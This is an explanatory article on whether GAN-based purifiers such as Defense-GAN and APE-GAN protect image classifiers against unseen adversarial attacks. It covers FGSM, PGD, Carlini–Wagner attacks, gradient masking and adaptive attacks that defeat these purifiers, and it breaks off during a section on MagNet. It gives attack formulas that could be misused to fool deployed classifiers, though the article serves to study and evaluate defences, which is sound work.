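# GAN-based defences against adversarial examples: do they generalise to unseen attacks?

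## What are GAN-based defences and unseen attacks?

A GAN-based defence uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to protect a classifier from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that the classifier gets them wrong. A GAN is a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other learns to tell it from real data. Researchers have proposed such defences since 2017, mostly for image classifiers, and have often reported high accuracy on "unseen" attacks, meaning attacks that they kept out of the defence's training. "Unseen" covers several different situations, and the significance of a reported accuracy depends on which one the researchers tested.

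### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a wrong class they had chosen. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see.

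The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, labelled "panda". They then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The result looks like the same photograph, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon".

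Goodfellow and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why such a small change matters. Take a classifier that computes a single weighted sum of its pixel values. If each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If, for illustration, ε = 0.1 and every weight has size 0.1, the sum grows by 7.84. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the sum by only about 0.28, because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out, whereas in an adversarial example they all push the sum the same way. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

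This problem has persisted beyond early networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same phenomenon and still uses a panda as its introductory example.

### Threat models, budgets and norms

No defence can protect a classifier against every possible change, because an attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a gibbon, which would make "gibbon" the correct label. A defence therefore needs a threat model that specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). They also point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

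The "by how much" is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest distance the attacker may put between the original image and the altered one. Distance needs a ruler, and work on images mostly uses three, all of them norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them on pixel values that run from 0 to 1:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
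- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every pixel's change, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

Two changes to an MNIST digit show how far the rulers can disagree.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Ten pixels flip from black to white | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |

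An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows the faint haze over the whole digit but not the ten specks, and an L0 budget of 10 does the reverse. The two perturbations are nearly the same size in L2. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms perfectly measures what people notice, and they use them largely because other researchers do.

Once the norm and budget are fixed, researchers want to know the classifier's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can try every change, but Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to bound it. Researchers can try to prove a lower bound, which is sound but hard, or run attacks, which give an upper bound. If the attacks are weak, the upper bound may be far too high.

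### How the attacks search

In this literature, an attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Most attacks follow gradients. Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label y little probability. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, does this in one step:

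$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM uses only the sign of that change and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one pass of backpropagation to compute the gradient, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this makes it suitable for tasks that need many adversarial examples, such as attacking a whole training set. However, the attack is crude, because the gradient at the starting point may not accurately predict the loss a full step away.

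Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and looks at the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack within a fixed budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step carries it outside the budget. For an L∞ budget of 0.1, Π clips each pixel to within 0.1 of its original value, so a pixel that began at 0.5 must end each step between 0.4 and 0.6. Mądry and colleagues also restart the search from many random points inside the budget, in case the search from one point fails. FGSM is PGD with a single step.

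Both methods fix the budget first and do as much damage as they can within it. The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. For a change δ and a target class t, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Here Z holds the network's raw scores for the classes, before it converts them to probabilities. As long as some other class outscores the target, f is positive and the search has a reason to keep changing the image. Once the target wins, the size of the change dominates. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value by repeated halving of an interval. The setting κ controls how decisively the target class must win. At κ = 0 a bare win is enough, so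 the finished image sits right beside the boundary between two classes. There are versions for L0, L2 and L∞.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), also looks for the smallest change, usually in L2, but uses geometry to find it. If a classifier were linear, the boundary between any two classes would be flat, and the shortest path to it would be a perpendicular line whose length a formula gives exactly. Real classifiers have curved boundaries, so DeepFool replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats both steps from the new point until the label changes. The attack is untargeted because it goes to whichever wrong class is nearest.

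The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a small number of pixels. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute how strongly each pixel affects the score of each class. They then build a saliency map that ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others. The attack alters the highest-ranked pixels, recomputes the map, and repeats this until the label flips or it reaches a limit on altered pixels. On MNIST, it changed about 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

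An attack family is a group of attacks that make the same kind of change to an input or search for that change in a similar way. JSMA and the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack are in one family because both make sparse changes, while FGSM and PGD are in another. Testing a defence on ten attacks from one family is therefore a narrower test than using ten attacks from different families.

### The game inside a GAN

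Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a way to learn what a collection of data looks like. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). Its discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that the image came from the real collection. Training sets the two against each other over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

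$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the total and adjusting G to lower it. Goodfellow and his co-authors compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each improving in response to the other. They prove that with unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is always optimal, generated images end up with the same distribution as real ones, so the discriminator can do no better than return ½ for every image.

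In practice, training falls short of this. If the generator gets too far ahead of the discriminator, it can map many different values of z to the same image, and its output loses variety. This leaves a gap in the generator range, the set of all images that the generator can produce, so a defence may find no close match there for an ordinary photograph.

GANs and adversarial examples share the word "adversarial" mostly by coincidence. In a GAN, it describes a contest between two networks during training, which involves no attacker, so the name does not imply that a GAN is robust to adversarial examples.

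### What the GAN does in a defence

Many of these defences use the GAN as a purifier, a model that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier, and leave the classifier unchanged. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) searches the images its generator can produce for the one closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator to turn an attacked image back into its original in one pass.

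Other researchers use the GAN only while training the classifier, then discard it. In some of this work, the generator produces the attacks. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, describe an early scheme by Lee and colleagues in which the classifier replaces the discriminator and trains on adversarial examples from the generator. According to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), the advantage is that a generator produces more varied examples than PGD and similar attacks, whose examples tend to resemble one another. The generator's changes are easy to limit, because the output of a final tanh layer lies between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by ε ensures that no pixel changes by more than ε.

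The GAN can also regularise the classifier during training by steering it towards some ways of telling classes apart and away from others. *GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) trains a discriminator against the classifier itself to regulate which features the classifier relies on.

GANs can also be used to detect attacks. A generator that has learned only clean images should reproduce a clean image well and an attacked one badly, and Samangouei and colleagues expect attacked images to lie further from the generator's range. A detector can measure the distance from the input to the nearest image the generator can make and reject the input if that distance exceeds a threshold.

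### Unseen in what respect?

An unseen attack is one not used to train or tune the defence. This definition does not specify how the attack differs from what was used in training.

An unseen attack differs least from the training attack when it uses a new algorithm within the same budget. Suppose a designer trains a defence on FGSM images with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and then tests it on PGD images with the same budget. PGD searches differently, but every image it can return was already permitted. Mądry and colleagues point out that a classifier that is right under all the changes in the allowed set is right whatever procedure picks the change. A defence that stops FGSM but fails against PGD was therefore never robust within that budget, and calling this a failure to generalise slightly understates the problem.

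A larger budget or a new norm gives the attacker images that were previously off limits, and a defence can fail on these without contradicting any claim its designer made. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, and a critic who fools it with L∞ changes below 0.1. They call this finding useful but don't count it as a break, because the designer claimed nothing about L∞. On an MNIST digit, an L∞ change of 0.1 can reach an L2 distance of 2.8, as in the haze above, which exceeds the budget of 1.5. Some changes don't fit within any small norm budget. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that use printed patches, stickers, clothing and projected light. Bauer and Bindschaedler describe attackers who use a generative model to make a misclassified image from scratch, which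 leaves no perturbation for a purifier to remove.

Published lists of unseen attacks tend to mix these differences. For example, Shen and colleagues train their purifier on FGSM images, which are L∞ changes. They test it on DeepFool and the original search by Szegedy and colleagues (both L2), JSMA (L0), and all three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack. All of these test attacks change both the algorithm and the norm, except the L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which changes only the algorithm.

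An attack can also be new because the attacker made the examples on another model. Szegedy and colleagues found that a picture altered to mislead one network often misleads a second one with a different design or different training data. The algorithm may be plain FGSM and the budget unchanged, but the gradients come from a network that was not used to train the defence. In the last and hardest case, the attacker studies the finished defence and designs an attack for it, so the training set cannot have included that attack.

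Samangouei and colleagues train Defense-GAN's GAN on clean images only, and present it as a defence against any attack because it assumes nothing about how the attacker makes the examples. Every attack is then unseen in the sense of being a new algorithm, including FGSM, which was more than three years old at the time. The same is true of an ordinary classifier with no defence, such as GoogLeNet, which was not trained on FGSM images either. Calling an attack "unseen" describes the contents of a training set and does not by itself indicate how hard the attack is to withstand. If a designer chose the number of steps and restarts in Defense-GAN's search by checking accuracy on FGSM images, FGSM would no longer be unseen. When a classifier learns only from its own generator's attacks, every attack in the standard toolkit is also new to it, even at the perturbation budget used in training.

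### What the attacker knows

When a purifier P processes an image x before passing it to a classifier C, the whole system outputs C(P(x)). How much an attack tests this system depends heavily on which parts the attacker took into account.

In an oblivious attack, the attacker ignores P, computes gradients on C alone, and then feeds the resulting image to the full system. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying this threat model. Their position follows from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works.

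In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker cannot see inside C or P but can obtain a substitute model to attack. In the version that Samangouei and colleagues use, the attacker starts with 150 images, creates synthetic variations, sends them to the target for labels, and trains a substitute network on the labelled images. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute to produce adversarial examples that may also fool the target.

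White-box means that the attacker has the design and the weights. Somebody designs an adaptive attack after the defence is finalised, using knowledge of how it works. If a researcher with full access just runs FGSM at its default settings, the attack is white-box but not adaptive. If the purifier happens to hide the gradients that FGSM follows, a fault known as gradient masking, the attack will fail even though adversarial examples still exist. An adaptive attacker would notice this and find another route, perhaps a different loss function. An adaptive attack doesn't require the weights. Carlini and colleagues mention attackers who get round masked gradients just by querying the model for labels.

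Papers on GAN-based defences define white-box attacks differently. For Samangouei and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows both the classifier and the defence. Shen and colleagues also say that their defence resists white-box attacks, but they define these as attacks with complete access to the target model, meaning the classifier C without its purifier P. Their attacker takes no account of P, so the attack is oblivious in the terms used here.

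## Why might a GAN that cleans inputs stop any attack?

Adversarial training uses adversarial examples as well as ordinary images to train a classifier, so someone has to choose which attacks to include. According to *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025), this is why the method struggles with unseen attacks, since the classifier learns mainly from the perturbations generated for its training. A purifier might avoid this problem. Attackers can alter a picture of a handwritten 3 in countless ways, but they all start with a picture of a 3, so a model that has learned what clean digits look like might repair the damage whichever attack caused it.

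### The idea before GANs

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes this idea geometrically. Almost every arrangement of grey values on a 28 × 28 grid looks like static. Those that look like digits form something like a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) in the space of all such images. Adversarial examples probably lie off the sheet, where the classifier may generalise poorly.

MagNet learns the sheet on which clean images lie using autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. It trains them only on clean images. If an autoencoder reproduces an input badly, the input is probably far from the sheet, and MagNet rejects it. Otherwise, MagNet passes the reproduction to the classifier in place of the input.

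Meng and Chen tried ten attack settings on MNIST, none of which they had used in training. MagNet handled more than 99% of the examples in nine of them and 92.0% in the tenth, the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The nine are less impressive than they sound, because in six of them the classifier still got between 72% and 97% of the examples right with no defence at all. The other four attacks were serious, though, and cut the undefended classifier to 19% or less. (A rejected adversarial example counts as a success in these figures.)

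In all ten settings, the attacker did not take MagNet into account. Meng and Chen also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the autoencoder and classifier together, with the rejection step removed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fell to about zero.

### How Defense-GAN cleans an image

Defense-GAN keeps the geometry and replaces the autoencoder with the generator of a GAN. Samangouei and colleagues use a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability:

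$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))\big]$$

The discriminator tries to score real images higher than generated ones, and the generator tries to close that gap in scores. This version of the GAN was chosen because it trains more stably than the original. It is trained on the classifier's training images, without their labels.

The cleaning happens when an image x arrives. Defense-GAN looks for the input z* that makes the generator draw something as close to x as possible:

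$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

Defense-GAN starts from a random z, measures how the squared distance changes with each number in z, and moves z a little in the direction that reduces the distance. This is gradient descent again, but only z changes, while the generator's weights and the image stay fixed. The search can easily get stuck at a poor match, so Defense-GAN runs it from R random starting points, takes L steps from each, and keeps the closest result, G(z*). The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x.

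The main tests used L = 200 gradient steps for each of R = 10 restarts, or 2,000 steps per image. Because the restarts can run in parallel, this took roughly two-thirds of a second per image on a graphics card of the time. The classifier can train on the original training images, the generator's reconstructions of them, or both.

The same search also gives the distance that a detector uses to flag attacks. Samangouei and colleagues tested such a detector on FGSM images and found that it worked best when the search used many steps and restarts. When ε was very small, the detector could not catch attacks without also raising many false alarms. This limitation matters less because cleaning removes small perturbations best.

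### Why it should work against any attack

Defense-GAN's training includes no attacks, so it can't overfit to a particular one. The classifier also receives only images that the generator can produce, even though an attacker can submit any image within the perturbation budget. Those images will all be convincing digits if the generator produces nothing else.

Samangouei and colleagues support half of this argument with theory. If the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks towards zero. Clean images should therefore pass through almost unchanged, and the defence should reduce accuracy only slightly. The researchers offer the other half, that the search will remove the adversarial noise, as a hypothesis, reasoning that the noise follows a different distribution from the GAN's training images.

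A simplified case shows why the hypothesis is plausible. Suppose the generator's range were a flat 50-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and a perturbation pointed in a random direction. Replacing the perturbed image with the closest point on the surface would keep, on average, only 50/784 of the perturbation's squared length, or about a quarter of its length. This would remove most of the perturbation, whichever algorithm had produced it.

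An attacker's perturbation is not random, however. If it is computed on the classifier alone, there is no particular reason for it to line up with the generator's range, and the search may still remove most of it. An attacker who knows the generator can choose a perturbation that runs along the surface, and the search will then keep all of it. If every image in the range looked like a definite digit and the classifier labelled all of them correctly, such a perturbation would only turn one digit into another, and the new label would be correct. The theory above guarantees neither condition.

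Samangouei and colleagues also argue that an attacker would struggle to compute the necessary gradients. The final z depends on x through all L steps of the search, so the attacker has to apply the chain rule back through each step, which becomes computationally impractical as L grows. This makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. *Adversarial purification with the manifold hypothesis* (2024) lists Defense-GAN among the purifiers that later proved vulnerable to attacks using approximate gradients.

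### What the Defense-GAN tests found

The most striking results are for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues used four classifiers of different designs, A to D, to compare Defense-GAN with MagNet and with adversarial training on FGSM images. The table gives the share of images each classifier labelled correctly.

| Condition | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
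|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.997 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.141 | 0.032 | 0.126 | 0.032 |
| Attack, Defense-GAN | 0.989 | 0.916 | 0.989 | 0.983 |
| Attack, MagNet | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Attack, FGSM adversarial training | 0.077 | 0.280 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

For three of the four classifiers, Defense-GAN lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Adversarial training did badly on an attack it had not trained on, as the argument for purifiers predicts. But this was a weak form of adversarial training. It used only one-step FGSM examples, and classifier B got just 6% right even on FGSM. The comparison doesn't include adversarial training on PGD examples, which Mądry and colleagues had already proposed.

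The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Carlini and Wagner search for a suitable constant c, whereas Samangouei and colleagues fixed c at 100 and ran the attack for 100 steps. They did give the attacker the random starting points of Defense-GAN's search, and found that this made little difference.

On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing, the four classifiers had accuracies of 0.879, 0.629, 0.896 and 0.875 under white-box FGSM with ε = 0.3, compared with 0.934, 0.747, 0.933 and 0.892 without an attack. Defense-GAN was also tested on small colour photographs of celebrities' faces, which a classifier had to label as male or female. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set with two labels. Defense-GAN kept accuracy between 90% and 93% under FGSM and a randomised version of it, but only between 75% and 82% under Carlini and Wagner's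 attack.

The black-box results, where the attacker runs FGSM on a substitute network, give reason for caution. The next table shows them for classifier A, with the same ε (0.3), L and R.

| Classifier A under FGSM | White-box | Black-box, first substitute | Black-box, second substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 0.217 | 0.634 | 0.543 |
| MNIST, Defense-GAN | 0.988 | 0.931 | 0.914 |
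| Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | 0.879 | 0.586 | 0.479 |

Without a defence, an attacker who can see the classifier does more damage than one who can't. With Defense-GAN the order reverses, and the same happens for classifiers B, C and D on both datasets. This can't reflect the true strength of a white-box attacker, who could always train a substitute and run the black-box attack instead. The reversal is probably due to gradient masking, in which the search made the gradients that FGSM followed useless, so the high white-box accuracies partly measure the attack's failure.

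### How L, R and ε change the result

The number of restarts strongly affects accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues varied it on MNIST with L = 100 and a black-box FGSM attack at ε = 0.3. With a single start, the classifier got 70% of clean images and 53% of attacked images right. With 20 starts, it got 99.7% and 94.6%. Evidently, a single search often ends at the wrong digit even on clean images.

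The number of search steps, L, has a different effect. As L rose from 25 to 1,600, accuracy on clean images rose steadily from 92.7% to 99.6%. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 79.6% to a peak of 93.3% at L = 400, then fell to 90.8% at L = 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce some of the adversarial noise along with the digit. Even on MNIST, then, the generator's range must contain images that carry part of the perturbation, contrary to the claim that it holds only clean-looking digits. Stopping the search early therefore helps protect the classifier.

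The best L is large enough to match the digit but small enough to avoid matching the noise, so it presumably depends on the kind of noise. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R are critical and may be hard to tune without knowledge of the attack. The defence may therefore still need examples of attacks to set L and R, even though it doesn't need them for training, and this would weaken the claim that it can stop any attack.

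Defense-GAN takes the effect of search length, L, as evidence that the search blocks white-box attacks. Under white-box FGSM on MNIST, classifier A kept 98.8% accuracy at L = 200 but only 94.7% at L = 25. The paper attributes this gap to the greater difficulty of computing gradients through a longer search. But short searches also reproduce clean images badly. In the black-box experiment, which used another classifier, accuracy on clean images at L = 25 was 92.7%. Poor reconstruction could account for much of the gap.

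A larger perturbation budget (ε) lowers accuracy far more on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. With L = 400, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 in the black-box attack reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues point out that people also find the clothing hard to recognise at ε = 0.3, so some of these failures may be due more to the budget than to the defence.

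### APE-GAN learns from one attack

Shen and colleagues took a more direct route with APE-GAN. Its generator receives an image instead of random numbers, shrinks it through a few layers, expands it again, and returns a cleaned version in a single pass. It learns from pairs, each consisting of an original image X and an FGSM version X′ of the same image. Training minimises

$$\ell = 0.7\,\ell_{\text{mse}} + 0.3\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$$

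$$\ell_{\text{mse}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\big(X_{i,j} - G(X')_{i,j}\big)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{n}\big[1 - \log D(G(X'_n))\big]$$

W and H are the image's width and height. The first term is the average squared difference between the cleaned image and the original, the usual loss for removing noise from photographs. The second term falls when the discriminator, which learns to distinguish originals from cleaned images, classifies cleaned images as originals.

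Unlike Defense-GAN, APE-GAN can't be called independent of attacks. The hope is that a network trained to remove one kind of adversarial noise will also remove others. Shen and colleagues tested this on the attacks below, and also tested a classifier with FGSM adversarial training and no purifier. The figures are percentage error rates on MNIST. L-BFGS is the attack used by Szegedy and colleagues, named after its optimisation routine.

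| Attack | Norm | No defence | APE-GAN | FGSM adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (used in training) | L∞ | 96.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| L-BFGS | L2 | 93.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 97.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | L2 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | L∞ | 100.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | L0 | 100.0 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| JSMA | L0 | 97.8 | 38.6 | 33.6 |

The cost on clean images was small, with the error rate rising from 0.8% to 1.2%.

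Four of the unseen attacks did less damage than FGSM, the one attack that APE-GAN had trained on. This is because L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack all look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and Shen and colleagues set κ to 0 for the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. A slight change can therefore move the adversarial images back across the class boundary, which makes these attacks a weak test of a purifier. Shen and colleagues even had to store the adversarial images as unrounded numbers, because rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously degraded them.

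All of these attacks were oblivious, aimed at classifiers without APE-GAN. In the last column, FGSM adversarial training had an error rate of only 2.5% on Carlini and Wagner's L2 examples, yet in the Defense-GAN tests the same kind of training left classifiers with error rates of 72% to 99% under the same attack. The settings differed in other ways too, but the main difference is that Samangouei and colleagues aimed the attack at the adversarially trained classifier, whereas the examples in the APE-GAN tests came from other networks. Since plain FGSM training can score this well on transferred examples, APE-GAN's similar scores are weak evidence that it would survive a direct attack.

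### Why sparse changes get through

The two attacks most effective against APE-GAN both change a few pixels by a large amount. The generator was trained on FGSM at ε = 0.3, which changes every pixel by the same limited amount, so it learned to remove uniform noise from digits. The L2 and L∞ attacks also tend to spread small changes over many pixels, so this noise approximates them fairly well. But a black pixel that JSMA has turned white is as bright as real ink, and the training data had no examples of erasing such a pixel. If this explanation is right, APE-GAN generalises only to perturbations that resemble its training noise, whatever algorithm produces them.

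The effect of the perturbation budget, ε, supports this. FGSM caused an error rate of 2.8% at ε = 0.3, the value used in training, and 21.0% at ε = 0.4. This modest increase in the budget did more harm than four attack algorithms that were not used in training.

Training on FGSM may be only part of the explanation, though. MagNet was trained on no attacks, and its lowest MNIST score was also on an L0 attack. The drop was much smaller, perhaps partly because MagNet can also reject images, but it suggests that sparse changes are simply hard to clean. The pattern is also weaker on larger images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, APE-GAN's error rate on Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack was 29.4%, close to the 26.1% and 27.0% on the L2 and L∞ versions. Photographs that were cleaned but not attacked already had an error rate of 24.0%.

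A purifier without a GAN shows a similar gap. In *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested a denoiser called HGD on CIFAR-10 after training it on attacks that add noise. Its accuracy was between 88% and 91% against attacks of that kind, but only 44.7% against stAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of adding noise. However, its accuracy was 82.6% against ADef, which also deforms images, so the type of attack is only a rough guide to whether a purifier will work.

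### GAN purifiers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to build GAN purifiers for much the same reason. A defence published in April 2025 treats cleaning as image-toImage translation, in which a network learns to convert one kind of picture into another. Its designers wanted a method that would handle varied and even unseen attacks with little computation, and they report that it restored accuracy to 72% on average. An average over attacks can hide much lower accuracy against one of them. APE-GAN's accuracy on MNIST averages 89% over the seven attacks in the table above, but an attacker who is free to choose would use JSMA, against which its accuracy is 61%.

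The reasoning behind these defences has hardly changed since Defense-GAN. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* applies it to diffusion models, arguing that a purifier trained independently of the classifier and the threat model should handle unseen attacks better. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, agree that purification generalises better than adversarial training, but say it is less robust against particular attacks.

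Some recent GAN purifiers are trained on specific attacks. *HQMSGAN* (Stanly, Selvaraj and Paul, 2026) trains a generator containing a small simulated quantum circuit on clean images and adversarial examples from FGSM, PGD and two other iterative versions of FGSM. It tests the generator on the same four attacks, so none is held out. All four follow the sign of a gradient within an L∞ budget. The attacks are also oblivious, meaning that their gradients come from the classifier alone, without the purifier.

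The classifier also helps to train HQMSGAN. Three of the five terms in the generator's loss measure how the classifier responds to the cleaned image: the label it gives, its internal features, and the pixels it is most sensitive to. Stanly and colleagues give these terms weights of 8, 15 and 10, and the GAN's own adversarial term a weight of 0.001. The terms are on different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but this training is still very different from that of a purifier that learns only from clean images. HQMSGAN might work very well on the four attacks and the classifier used in its training, but that would be little evidence that it works on others.

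In *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) present AdvPurify-GAN as an alternative to defences that work only against specific attacks and require retraining the diagnostic model. They report that it compares favourably with existing adversarial training and purification methods under "standard attacks". A standard attack run on the diagnostic model alone would not account for the purifier, even if the purifier had never seen that attack. Stanly and colleagues describe AdvPurify-GAN as vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

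*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a GAN-based detector, notes that purifiers like Defense-GAN are slow, leave artefacts in the image, and work less well against adversarial patches. A patch can be a coherent picture, such as a printed sticker on a road sign. The argument for cleaning depends on the attacker's change looking unlike anything in a clean image, but a sticker may look natural.

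## What happens when the attack targets the cleaning GAN?

APE-GAN and Defense-GAN both reported good results against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Carlini and Wagner then ran a version of the attack that took the purifier into account, and APE-GAN failed on every image they tried. Defense-GAN resisted attack for longer, mainly because its search makes gradients hard to follow, but by 2019 attackers had cut its accuracy on MNIST to 3%.

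### The same attack, run through APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did not set out to attack APE-GAN. They added it because it turned out to be very similar to MagNet, one of their two intended targets. They took the code that Shen and colleagues had published with an invitation to break it, and made one change to their own attack. The original attack works on Z(x′), the classifier's raw scores for the altered image. The new version works on the scores after APE-GAN's generator G has cleaned that image:

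$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(G(x'))_i - Z(G(x'))_t,\; 0\Big)$$

To the attacker, APE-GAN's one-pass generator is just a few extra layers in front of the classifier, and backpropagation runs through them without difficulty.

The attack fooled the full system on 100% of the images. Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and picked a random wrong class as the target for each image. The table gives the average L2 size of the change needed.

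| Dataset | Without APE-GAN | With APE-GAN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

Even after the increase on CIFAR-10, the change is still tiny. An L2 change of 0.72, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.013, or roughly three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

APE-GAN had already passed a test against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Shen and colleagues ran the attack on the classifier alone and then cleaned the resulting images with APE-GAN, which gave an error rate of 1.5% on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10. The attack was equally "unseen" in both tests, since APE-GAN had trained only on FGSM images. Changing only the network whose gradients the attacker followed raised the MNIST error rate from 1.5% to 100%. The earlier score measured how well APE-GAN repairs images made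 to fool the undefended classifier.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the generator moved the attacked images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 before "cleaning" to 5.8 after. (They don't give the unit, and 4.3 doesn't match the distances in the table, so only the comparison is informative.) In their pictures, cleaning made faint lines introduced by the attack more pronounced. A purifier is itself a neural network, so an attacker can find inputs that make it misbehave, in this case by amplifying the changes it was meant to remove.

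### MagNet and the attacker's own copies

MagNet, which cleans images with autoencoders, assumes a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use but doesn't have the autoencoders' weights. It does not claim to resist an attacker who has those weights. To make it harder for an attacker to predict which autoencoder will clean an image, the defender trains several and picks one at random each time.

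Carlini and Wagner kept to these rules. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single small change that would work against all of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell_j(x') + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

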